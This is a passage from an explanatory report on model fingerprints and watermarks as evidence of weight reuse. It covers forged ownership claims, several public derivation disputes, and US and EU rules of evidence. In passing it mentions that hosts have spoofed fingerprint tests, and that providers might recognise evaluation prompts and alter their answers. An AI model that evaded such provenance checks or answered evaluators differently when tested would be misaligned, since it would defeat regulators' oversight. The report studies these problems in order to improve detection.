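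They did not test methods that examine weights or activations. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that fingerprints based on a model's parameters are often harder to forge but usually require more access to the model. An owner therefore has good reason to seek the weights when someone is determined to evade detection. The previous section's tests for reordered weights withstand some disguises, but they still need independent evaluation against someone who knows the test and tries to beat it.

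A dishonest host can also create a false match. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) reports making served models pass as other models on four fingerprint tests.

### False ownership claims

The accuser may be the dishonest party. Liu and colleagues consider an accuser who registers a supposedly secret mark that innocent models also match, and later uses it against someone else's model. Their study covers image classifiers, the main subject of earlier ownership research.

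In this setup, a judge runs the accuser's 100 test images through the suspect model, counts how many produce the claimed answers, and decides how many are enough to show derivation. For one well-known watermark, the highest count for an independent model was 10% and the lowest for a model derived from the marked one was 48%, which puts the midpoint at 29%. A threshold near 10% risks a finding against an innocent developer, while one near 48% lets a slightly altered copy pass.

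Liu and colleagues' false mark matched an independently trained model on 94% of the images, even though that model had a different architecture and its training images did not overlap with the accuser's. False claims succeeded against all six tested schemes at the midpoint threshold, and against most of them at the strictest one. One target was the model behind Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched on about 68% of the images. An accuser whose own model had 75% accuracy could still falsely claim a model with 86%.

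These results assume that the accuser has data similar to the suspect model's training data. That is realistic if the model was trained on common image collections, but less so if it was trained on rare or private data.

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to fingerprints that measure the distance between two models' outputs. For one method, false claims reduced the average distance to independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for actual copies. False claims were less effective against another method, Zest, where independent models remained 20% to 36% farther away than copies.

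The same problem affects large language models. Zhang and Zheng, who developed the SELF weight test, examined HuRef, a rival method that also uses a model's internals but depends on the tester's choice of input. Specially crafted input raised the similarity between two independent models from 28% to 95%, without any change to either model. Access to weights therefore does not prevent a false claim if the accuser also controls the input. SELF computes its fingerprint from the weights alone, so an accuser has no input to manipulate.

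Shao and colleagues defend against false claims by fixing a target signature in advance, which the suspect model must reproduce. Older methods only test whether the suspect behaves like the accuser's model. In their own experiments, Shao and colleagues' method identified every copy, flagged no independent model and stopped every false claim. Chain & Hash, a related scheme for language models, uses cryptography to select the secret answers so that the accuser can't freely choose them. Nasery and colleagues evaded this scheme, among others, so a mark that is hard to fake can still be easy to suppress.

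### Dated commitments and other defences

The most common safeguard against invented evidence is a dated commitment. Before releasing a model, the owner calculates a short cryptographic code from its own identity, the model, the test inputs and the expected answers, then publishes the code with a trusted date. The code doesn't reveal the secret inputs, but it will no longer match if the owner changes them later.

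Timestamping prevents an accuser from examining a competitor's model and then choosing inputs on which the two models happen to agree. It also lets a judge reject the later claim when two firms claim the same model. In 2023, however, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a timestamp.

A commitment does not show that a mark is unique. Liu and colleagues assumed that the accuser had committed to the mark before the innocent model existed, and all of their false claims still worked. A commitment also doesn't prove who trained the model. If a developer publishes weights without registering them, someone else could download them and register a fingerprint before the developer does.

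Shao and colleagues propose that a trusted third party register models and fingerprints and run the comparisons, so that the accuser doesn't control the test. Someone would have to run the registry, and developers would have to trust them with unreleased models. Shao and colleagues note that no mature legal rules exist for such a verifier.

The judge could also train several independent models and reject any mark that they match. Liu and colleagues trained theirs in 11 to 68 minutes each, but training large language models as controls would be far too expensive. The judge could use other developers' published models instead, though the accuser might have designed the mark to avoid matching them. Models released after the commitment date would be better controls, because the accuser could not have tested the mark on them.

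Developers can do little in advance to protect themselves from false matches. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier to resist misleading inputs, which reduced its false match rate from 94% to 32.5%, still above the 29% midpoint for the watermark described earlier. The classifier's accuracy also fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and this kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training.

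For fingerprints, it may be better to have the judge generate the test inputs, and only if a dispute arises. The owner would commit only to the model before release, and so could not prepare misleading inputs. With planted watermarks, the judge would have to choose the triggers before release, because the owner has to train them into the model. The judge would have to do this for every model an owner wanted to protect, even though most would never be the subject of a claim.

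## Disputes in which one model was alleged to derive from another

Most public disputes over reused weights began when an outsider posted evidence online, often within days of a model's release. The accused developer then responded publicly, with no neutral judge and no model fingerprint registered in advance. Accusations of distillation raise different questions because they concern a model's outputs. OpenAI made one such accusation against Moonshot AI in September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

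### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In June 2024, a user complained in MiniCPM's GitHub repository that the makers of Llama3-V had stolen academic work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. MiniCPM is a family of models that handle images as well as text. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes the evidence, which included a test on images of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. The answers were the corresponding modern characters.

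Few models can read these inscriptions, so a second model with the same skill probably took it from the first or learned from the same data. By contrast, a match between the two models' language weights might have shown only that both descend from Meta's Llama 3, as their names suggest. Zhang and Goldstein consider the approach of testing for such a skill useful in this case, but warn that it depends heavily on the questions, some of which only the base model's developer may know.

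### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means building a larger model, usually a mixture of experts, from a smaller model's weights and then continuing the training.

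The group's paper compares attention matrices. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used the following steps:

1. For each layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in the query matrix. This gives a list with one number per layer.
2. Rescale the list so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists, stretching the shorter one if the models have different numbers of layers.
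4. Repeat this for the key, value and output matrices.

The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known origins, including one that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and found that their curves closely resembled those of their base models.

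The method discards nearly all the information in the weights, which makes chance resemblance more likely. Suppose the standard deviations in one model's first four layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016, and those in another's are 0.030, 0.031, 0.032 and 0.033. The correlation is 1, even though the two lists share only a steady rise. Two developers who use similar designs and training recipes could easily produce similar trends.

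The paper's comparison doesn't rule this out. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some models of different sizes from one developer came close to the Pangu result. The comparison also covered only twelve models, which make 66 pairs. Even if all 66 pairs had been unrelated and none had matched, the false-positive rate could still have been as high as about 4.5%.

The paper nevertheless accuses Huawei of fabricating its technical report and suggests that the main contributors probably knew, which a correlation between weights can't show.

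HonestAGI's second piece of evidence was a copyright line in Huawei's published code, which, according to Zhang (2025), still read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This is good evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code, but a developer can use the code that runs a model without using the model's weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). It added that Pangu Pro MoE was the first large-scale model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Referring to that code would explain the copyright line but not the correlation.

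Despite its simplicity, the fingerprint performed well in later research. Zhang and Goldstein tested it on LeafBench, the benchmark also used to assess SELF, and it detected 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. But they note that LeafBench has no models scaled up from smaller ones, the kind of derivation HonestAGI alleged.

Zhang and Goldstein's own test calculates a p-value from the models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. For the model that Alibaba openly upcycled, the p-value was 10^-361,049. Zhang and Goldstein classify Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin" and caution that they did not design the test to make direct accusations.

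The dispute has no agreed outcome. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remains. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 would have let Huawei build on Qwen if it kept the required notices. The accusation mattered mainly because Huawei had presented the model as its own work and as proof of what its chips could do.

### Solar Open and GLM

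South Korea's government is funding a contest to develop independent AI models. The target is at least 95% of the performance of leading global models, according to Sim's Korean newspaper article *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*. Upstage, one of the five teams, presented its Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025.

On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, a smaller company, alleged that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the LayerNorm parameters of Upstage's model and those of GLM-4.5-Air, according to KoreaTechDesk. These parameters rescale the activations inside each layer, with one value for each dimension.

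A high cosine similarity is weak evidence of derivation for this kind of parameter. Developers usually start all the values at 1, and training tends to leave them positive, so two lists point in roughly the same direction even if the models are unrelated. For example, the lists (1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their correlation, which compares only how the values differ from each list's average, is −0.5.

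For two long, independent lists whose values vary around their averages by the same proportion s,

cosine similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + s²)

If the spread s is about 18.2%, the result is 0.968, which is the figure Ko published. A spread of that size in both models would explain his figure without any copying.

Lim Sung-bin, a statistics professor at Korea University, made a related objection in Sim's article. He said that similar LayerNorm parameters did not rule out that Upstage had trained its model from scratch, and recommended also examining the parameters' variance and absolute differences. He would find it more suspicious if unusually large values appeared in the same positions in both models.

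*solar vs glm*, a published comparison of the two models, also concludes that LayerNorm parameters alone can't show whether one derives from the other. It reports a correlation of about 1.0 between GLM and a model derived from it, and about 0.02 between GLM and Microsoft's Phi, which is independent. It recommends further tests with HuRef and REEF. REEF would have been risky, since it flagged every unrelated pair in Tang and colleagues' comparison.

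Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the allegation the same day and promised to release the model's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and experiment logs. He then presented the company's case at a public meeting in Seoul on 2 January, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports.

Training records are more direct evidence of whether one model derives from another than a similarity score is. To fake them, a developer would need a series of checkpoints that lead plausibly from random weights to the finished model. An independent tester could also repeat part of the training from one checkpoint and check whether it leads towards the next.

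The plagiarism dispute over Upstage's AI model ended within days. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the science minister thanked both chief executives and that a presidential adviser praised the "clean resolution". Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* reports that companies in the industry unanimously called for a scientific and transparent verification system, which would be more systematic than a hastily arranged meeting.

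Upstage also faced a complaint about its code, separate from Ko's allegation about the weights. Kim told Digital Today that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, under the Apache 2.0 licence, to make Solar Open easier to run. He denied manipulating the licence, but said the company had changed the wording to credit the source accurately.

### What "from scratch" covers

Other teams in the Korean contest faced questions about parts of their models. *中国模型，全球底座* ("Chinese Models, Global Base", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the vision and audio encoders in Naver's model resembled those of Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder turns an image or a sound into numbers that the language model can process. SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled DeepSeek's. According to Huxiu, at least three of the five teams used Chinese open-source models.

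That count combines reused code with reused weights, and whether either matters depends on the meaning of "from scratch". Three possible definitions would treat the teams differently:

| Definition | Solar Open, on Upstage's account | A model with a ready-made encoder | A newly trained model run with borrowed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's weights start from random values | Passes | Passes | Passes |
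| All weights start from random values | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| All weights, designs and code are new | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The strictest definition is impractical because nearly every developer builds on published designs and software. The choice between the other two depends on the contest's purpose. If the state wants language models trained on Korean data, a foreign encoder may not matter much. If it wants companies that can rebuild every part of a model without foreign help, a team that relies on a foreign encoder has not shown that it can do so.

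The EU's one-third criterion would be little help with this choice. It measures how much training a modifier has added, but the rules of a contest for independent models also have to cover what each team took from others. A team could use an enormous amount of compute to train its language model and still depend on a small encoder that it didn't train.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). Rakuten developed the model under GENIAC, a government-backed programme, and published the weights under Apache 2.0. The model card credited "the best from the open-source community" without naming a base model in the description.

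Within a day, developers found that the model's configuration file listed its type as "deepseek_v3", according to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site. The model's width of 7,168, its 61 layers and its total of 671 billion parameters also matched DeepSeek-V3.

A configuration file describes a model's design, so these entries alone don't prove that Rakuten reused DeepSeek's weights. A developer who trained new weights with the same design would need the same entries to run them. But both sets of weights are public, so anyone with enough computer memory could compare them directly.

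KOCPC and Huxiu report that Rakuten left out DeepSeek's MIT licence and added a NOTICE file after criticism. Huxiu describes the NOTICE file as acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright, which makes it stronger evidence of reuse than the configuration file.

Rakuten could license its own changes under Apache 2.0, but the MIT licence required it to keep DeepSeek's copyright notice and licence text. Such omissions were common, as the survey of permissively labelled models described earlier shows. Rakuten's attracted more attention than most because the project had state support and the company had promoted the model as a national achievement.

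The version of DeepSeek-V3 that Rakuten used also matters. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first released the model in December 2024 and published an improved version under the MIT licence the following March. The earlier weights remain under their original terms, which are different. The details developers found in the configuration file don't show which version Rakuten used.

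### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In a similar case the same month, Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Within hours, a developer named Fynn inspected the API's responses and found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*. The "rl" presumably stood for reinforcement learning.

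BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot AI staff then found that Composer 2's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. They publicly asked Cursor about payment and compliance with the licence. A matching tokeniser is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a developer can adopt another company's tokeniser and train new weights. A different tokeniser doesn't rule out derivation either. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokeniser and retrained it on 12 billion tokens, and their test still detected the model's origin.

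Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss" and promised to correct this for the next model.

The legal question was whether Cursor had to display Kimi's name. BestHub puts the licence's thresholds at 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue, and Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) specifies that the revenue figure is monthly. Financial Express reports that Cursor's annual revenue had passed $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the revenue threshold.

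Cursor might still have had no duty to display the name. Moonshot AI's official account congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. If that arrangement replaced the standard licence, its terms would determine what Cursor had to display. Moonshot AI's approval ended the dispute but left open the harder question of whether a model still counts as Kimi after another company has modified it and supplied three-quarters of the compute.

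### HUMAIN M3 and MiniMax M3

HUMAIN, a company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released HUMAIN M3 on 2 September 2026 and described it as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had the same "M3" name and size as MiniMax M3, a recent Chinese model. Both had 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Huxiu reported that Sultan Alfaifi, who had announced the model, then confirmed that HUMAIN had developed it from MiniMax's model.

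The admission establishes the derivation, which the matching sizes had only given good reason to suspect. Huxiu's article is less careful about Sarvam AI, an Indian company that said it had trained its model from scratch. It treats the model as essentially DeepSeek's because the model uses the same attention design and reinforcement-learning method. DeepSeek has published both techniques, so any developer can use them without taking its weights. Sarvam's chief executive acknowledged only that the team admired DeepSeek and learned from it.

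### Which evidence settled the disputes

| Suspect model | Evidence that started the dispute | What settled the facts | Rule or claim at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | Statistics of the weights, copyright line in the code | Nothing so far | Huawei's claim of independent development |
| Solar Open 100B | Similar LayerNorm parameters | Public verification, with training records offered | The contest's demand for an independent model |
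| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Configuration file | NOTICE file crediting DeepSeek | The MIT licence's notice requirement |
| Composer 2 | Model identifier in API responses | Cursor's admission | Kimi's display duty |
| HUMAIN M3 | Same name and size | HUMAIN's admission | The "100% Saudi" description |

Two of these five disputes began with statistical comparisons of weights, but the comparisons did not settle either one. In the Korean case, the training records contradicted the conclusion suggested by the published similarity score. A fingerprint came closest to being decisive in the earlier dispute over Llama3-V, where the test used the model's answers rather than its weights.

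Names and files worked better because the accused developers could hardly explain them away, and two of the three admitted the derivation almost immediately. But these traces are easy to remove. A modifier that changed the identifier, rewrote the configuration file and trained a new tokeniser would leave investigators with little but statistical tests. Known disputes probably overrepresent careless modifiers, so they are a poor guide to how useful fingerprints would be against careful ones.

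None of the news reports on these disputes mentions a lawsuit. One reason may be that the accusers often had no licence to enforce. HonestAGI did not own Qwen, Sionic AI did not own GLM, and the developers who examined Rakuten's files did not own DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot AI owned the model in its dispute, but had a commercial arrangement that covered Cursor's use. Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers often care more about wide adoption than licence fees, which would give them little reason to sue firms that spread their models.

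## Fingerprints and watermarks as evidence before courts and regulators

None of the disputes in the previous section led to a reported ruling on a model fingerprint. A court or regulator may have issued one without attracting attention, but with no well-known precedent, lawyers have to rely on the general rules of evidence. Under those rules, the value of a test depends on the legal question.

### Which evidence fits which question

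| Legal question | Most useful evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a licence's derivative clause cover the suspect model? | Matching weights or a planted mark | Whether the clause covers this kind of modification and binds this firm |
| Did the firm copy the base model, as a copyright claim requires? | Matching weights or a planted mark | Whether copyright protects the weights, and whose copy the firm used |
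| Did the firm train on another model's outputs? | Watermarked outputs, distillation tests, account logs | How the firm obtained the outputs and which terms it accepted |
| Did the modification use more than a third of the original training compute? | Training records and hardware logs | How to treat estimates close to the threshold |
| Did the modification significantly change the model? | Capability tests of both models | How much change is significant |
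| Does cumulative compute exceed 10^25 FLOP? | Matching weights to identify the base model, then training records | How to count merged models |

The first two rows leave out similar behaviour because it does not by itself show reuse. It can also come from similar training data or a shared teacher model. A planted mark also appears in a model's answers, but the owner chose those answers at random, so there are far fewer innocent explanations for another model giving them.

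None of the fingerprints described earlier estimates how much compute a modifier used. Their designers wanted them to survive modification, so a good fingerprint changes little however much training the modifier adds. The changes that do occur are also a poor guide to compute. Under the SELF test, a version of Llama 2 that had been pruned but not retrained was further from the original than CodeLlama-7B, which had been trained on another 500 billion tokens. A regulator that inferred compute from distance would wrongly conclude that the pruned model had received more training.

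### A planted mark that proved copying but not infringement

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the US Supreme Court dealt with a planted mark in a telephone directory. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, included some invented subscribers in its directory to detect copying. Feist wanted Rural's listings for a directory covering a larger area, and used them after Rural refused to license them. Feist's directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four of the invented ones.

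The real listings were weak evidence of copying, because two accurate, independently compiled directories of the same town will contain the same names and numbers. Good models share correct answers for much the same reason. But Feist could not have found the invented subscribers through its own research, so their presence in its directory proved that it had copied.

Rural still lost because the Court held that copyright protects only the original parts of a work, and that an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers had none.

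If Llama contained secret triggers and a suspect model gave the secret responses, Meta could prove that somebody had copied the weights. It would still lose a copyright claim if copyright does not protect weights. The triggers would help more with a contract claim, because Meta would not have to show that the weights were original, though it would still face the other obstacles to such claims.

### Expert evidence in US federal courts

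A federal judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the court understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
- the expert's opinion applies them reliably to the case.

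In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors for judging whether a method is reliable: testing, error rate, standards for using the method, peer review, and acceptance among specialists. No single factor is decisive. The exact test of model weights from Zhu and colleagues would do better on most of them than the query test from Nikolić and colleagues, which counts matching next tokens.

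Researchers have tested both methods on models of known origin, but the largest model in Nikolić and colleagues' study had only 4 billion parameters. An expert who applied the query test to a model a hundred times that size would have to explain why it should still work.

The weight test has a guaranteed false-positive rate if the base model's training treated all hidden units alike, which the owner can show with its training code. A high p-value would be weaker evidence for an accused firm, because shuffling a copy's hidden units can hide the copying. For the query test, the developers' study found that 5 to 10% of reported matches were wrong.

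Neither test seems to have an official protocol. The expert has few choices to make in the weight test beyond which layers to compare, but in the query test must choose the prompts, control models and chat format, any of which can change the result. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a protocol before testing.

**Peer review.** Judges value publication mainly because it lets other specialists find mistakes. Stemma's developers, for example, found that differences in prompt format seemed to weaken the query test considerably. A defendant can use this criticism, but it also shows an expert how to run the test properly. Specialists can check the proof behind the weight test without training any models.

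Both methods are weakest on **general acceptance**. Researchers introduced them recently and still disagree about which fingerprints work. The statistics behind them, such as rank correlation and tests of proportions, are long established, but that doesn't mean specialists accept this use of them. Acceptance could matter more in some state courts. California's courts require it for new scientific techniques, and Californian law governs the Llama 4 licence.

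A federal judge would probably admit the weight test if the expert used it carefully. The query test is more doubtful as the only evidence of derivation, but an expert could offer it alongside other evidence, such as a leftover model identifier.

Judges can also exclude an opinion that goes too far beyond the data. An expert with a tiny p-value could say that the two models' weights almost certainly have a common origin. That result would not show that the defendant stole the model or lied about it, because both firms might have started from the same public model.

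### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts' rules committees have drafted a new Rule 707 for cases where a party submits a program's output without calling an expert to explain it. Under the version reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a court could admit this evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702. According to Stone's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, the party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and that the system had applied reliable methods to the facts.

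Law360 (2025) includes the example of a digital analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. A fingerprint comparison of two models is a similar kind of analysis. The draft rule would probably cover READER, which uses a trained classifier to identify the model behind a conversation. It might not cover a short program that calculates a rank correlation, because the committee was mainly concerned with machine learning and the draft exempts simple scientific instruments. The distinction would seldom matter in a large dispute, where the claimant would call an expert anyway.

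The rule will not take effect soon. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the committee received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice called the draft overly broad, while the American Bar Association considered it redundant.

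The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised its draft of Federal Rule of Evidence 707 in May but did not recommend adopting it (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years away.

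Until then, a party that submits a program's output alone can try to rely on Rule 901, which calls for evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". The owner of a fingerprinting tool would struggle to show this without someone to explain the tool's error rates.

### Free evaluation of evidence in Europe

Many European courts do not screen expert methods in this way. Under the principle of free evaluation of evidence, the judge considers everything the parties have properly submitted, decides how much weight to give it and gives reasons. A German court, for example, could look at the results of the query test without first deciding whether the test was admissible.

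German judges usually appoint their own expert on technical questions. They treat a report that one party commissioned as part of that party's argument. This makes it harder for a claimant to try five fingerprints and show the court only the best result. But few people know the field well, and some of those who do work for model developers, so a court could struggle to find a suitable expert.

In GEMA's case against OpenAI, the Munich court inferred what the models contained from the lyrics they produced. That inference was easier than identifying a base model from its answers, because a long passage of matching lyrics has few other explanations.

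German judges evaluate evidence freely, but the claimant must still convince them to a degree of certainty that leaves no reasonable doubt, even if some doubt remains possible in theory. This is a higher standard than in a US civil case, where the claimant wins if its account is more likely than not.

The standard of proof can decide a case that depends on a fingerprint. At its published error rates, a Stemma match multiplies the odds of derivation by about 88 (87.8% divided by 1%). That meets the American standard if the other evidence puts the probability of derivation above about 1.1%. German courts do not express their standard as a number, but if it meant 95%, the other evidence would have to put the probability at about 18% or higher.

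### Burden of proof and access to the suspect's weights

The claimant normally has to prove derivation. In a US copyright case, a claimant without direct evidence of copying can rely on the defendant's access to the work and on similarities that suggest copying. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so access is easy to show and the dispute is mainly about the similarities. The defendant does not have to prove that it trained from random weights, although training records would be its best answer to a strong match.

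If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner can run every test before going to court. Cases are harder when the model runs only on the defendant's servers, because the defendant then holds the best evidence and the owner needs a court order to see it.

#### Discovery in the United States

A claimant in an American court must first state enough facts to make its claim plausible. If the case continues, each side can demand relevant material from the other through discovery, as long as the request is proportionate to the dispute. The original model's owner could ask for the suspect model's weights, earlier checkpoints, training logs and compute records. It could also subpoena a cloud company that hosted the training.

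Query tests suit the early stage of a case. Qiu and colleagues describe provenance tools as a way to screen models before more expensive checks, such as manual review by experts. A match that is too weak to win a case may still justify inspecting the weights, particularly if the two models also share an unusual tokeniser. The owner should record its prompts, controls and results during testing, because the defendant can change the model behind an API at any time.

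The defendant will want to keep its weights secret. A judge can allow only outside experts to examine them, and only on the defendant's computers. SELF would suit this arrangement because it reduces a model to a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers, which the expert could take away without the weights. The expert would also have to check that the defendant had supplied the right model, for example by comparing how those weights and the public service respond to the same prompts.

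In discovery, each side can demand evidence from the other. A developer that accuses a competitor of distillation would have to hand over the account logs behind its accusation, and the competitor's experts could look for other explanations of the traffic. The developer could ask what the competitor did with the outputs, which the developer's own logs cannot show. The judge could penalize either side for destroying records that it should have kept for the case.

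#### Disclosure in the EU

Most continental courts give claimants less access to the other side's documents. In intellectual property cases, however, a 2004 EU directive on enforcement lets claimants ask the court to order the other side to produce specified evidence, once they have presented the evidence reasonably available to them. They can also ask for measures to preserve evidence before the case begins, in some circumstances without warning the defendant. A query test could be part of the evidence for either request.

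The directive covers intellectual property but not ordinary contract claims. A developer with no copyright or database right in its weights therefore lacks both its strongest legal claim and the best way to get access to the defendant's weights, and would have to rely on national procedure. German courts can help a little. If the defendant knows facts that the claimant cannot discover, it may have to give a detailed account instead of a bare denial, which could include explaining how it trained its model.

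People harmed by a modified model can also use the new Product Liability Directive. Once they present a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office may need to know where a model came from, even though it does not enforce licences. Suppose a firm reports that it trained a model from scratch with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a comparison of weights shows that the firm started from the invented base model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the cumulative total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. That total triggers the Act's presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, while the firm's reported figure alone would not.

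#### Requests for information

The AI Office can begin by asking the provider for information. *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include the name of the base model and the training logs. Providers that ignore a request or give misleading answers risk a fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

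Article 91 mentions only providers. A firm that modified a model and claims to have stayed below the one-third criterion could therefore argue that it is not a provider and doesn't have to hand over its compute records, even though those records would show whether the claim is true. The Commission could reply that it must be able to check who is a provider, but the article does not expressly give it that power. The Commission could still ask the original provider how much compute the base model took.

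#### Evaluations

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may also do so to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to its hosting infrastructure. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's experts may also inspect and change the system's state while they use the model. With this access, they could run any of the tests of weights and activations described earlier. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluation, which makes it harder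 for the provider to recognise test prompts and alter the answers.

When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with a model provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people who know fingerprinting best. The study on watermarked outputs came from Meta, for example, and OpenAI helped fund the one on identifying teacher models.

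Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the Commission's documents without redactions, which should help them check a fingerprint comparison. The base model's developer has no similar right. Even if the Commission found a clear match, the developer could not simply use the Commission's file to sue for breach of its licence.

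#### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

Some requests covered security, including how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, as well as external evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered compliance with copyright rules. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese firms.

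None of these accounts mentions questions about base models or modifications, but they only summarise the requests. The copyright questions might still reveal some derivations. Mondaq reports that the AI Office asked companies for detailed summaries of their training data. A modifier whose summary covered only its own additions would have to explain where the rest of the model came from.

Regulators could also learn about a hidden base model from complaints and whistleblowers. Mondaq explains that firms that build a general-purpose model into their own systems have a statutory right to complain about its provider. A base model's developer does not have that right merely because somebody modified its model, but Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened a general complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. An employee who had seen the training run could identify the base model and, unlike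 a fingerprint, could also reveal how much compute the firm had added.
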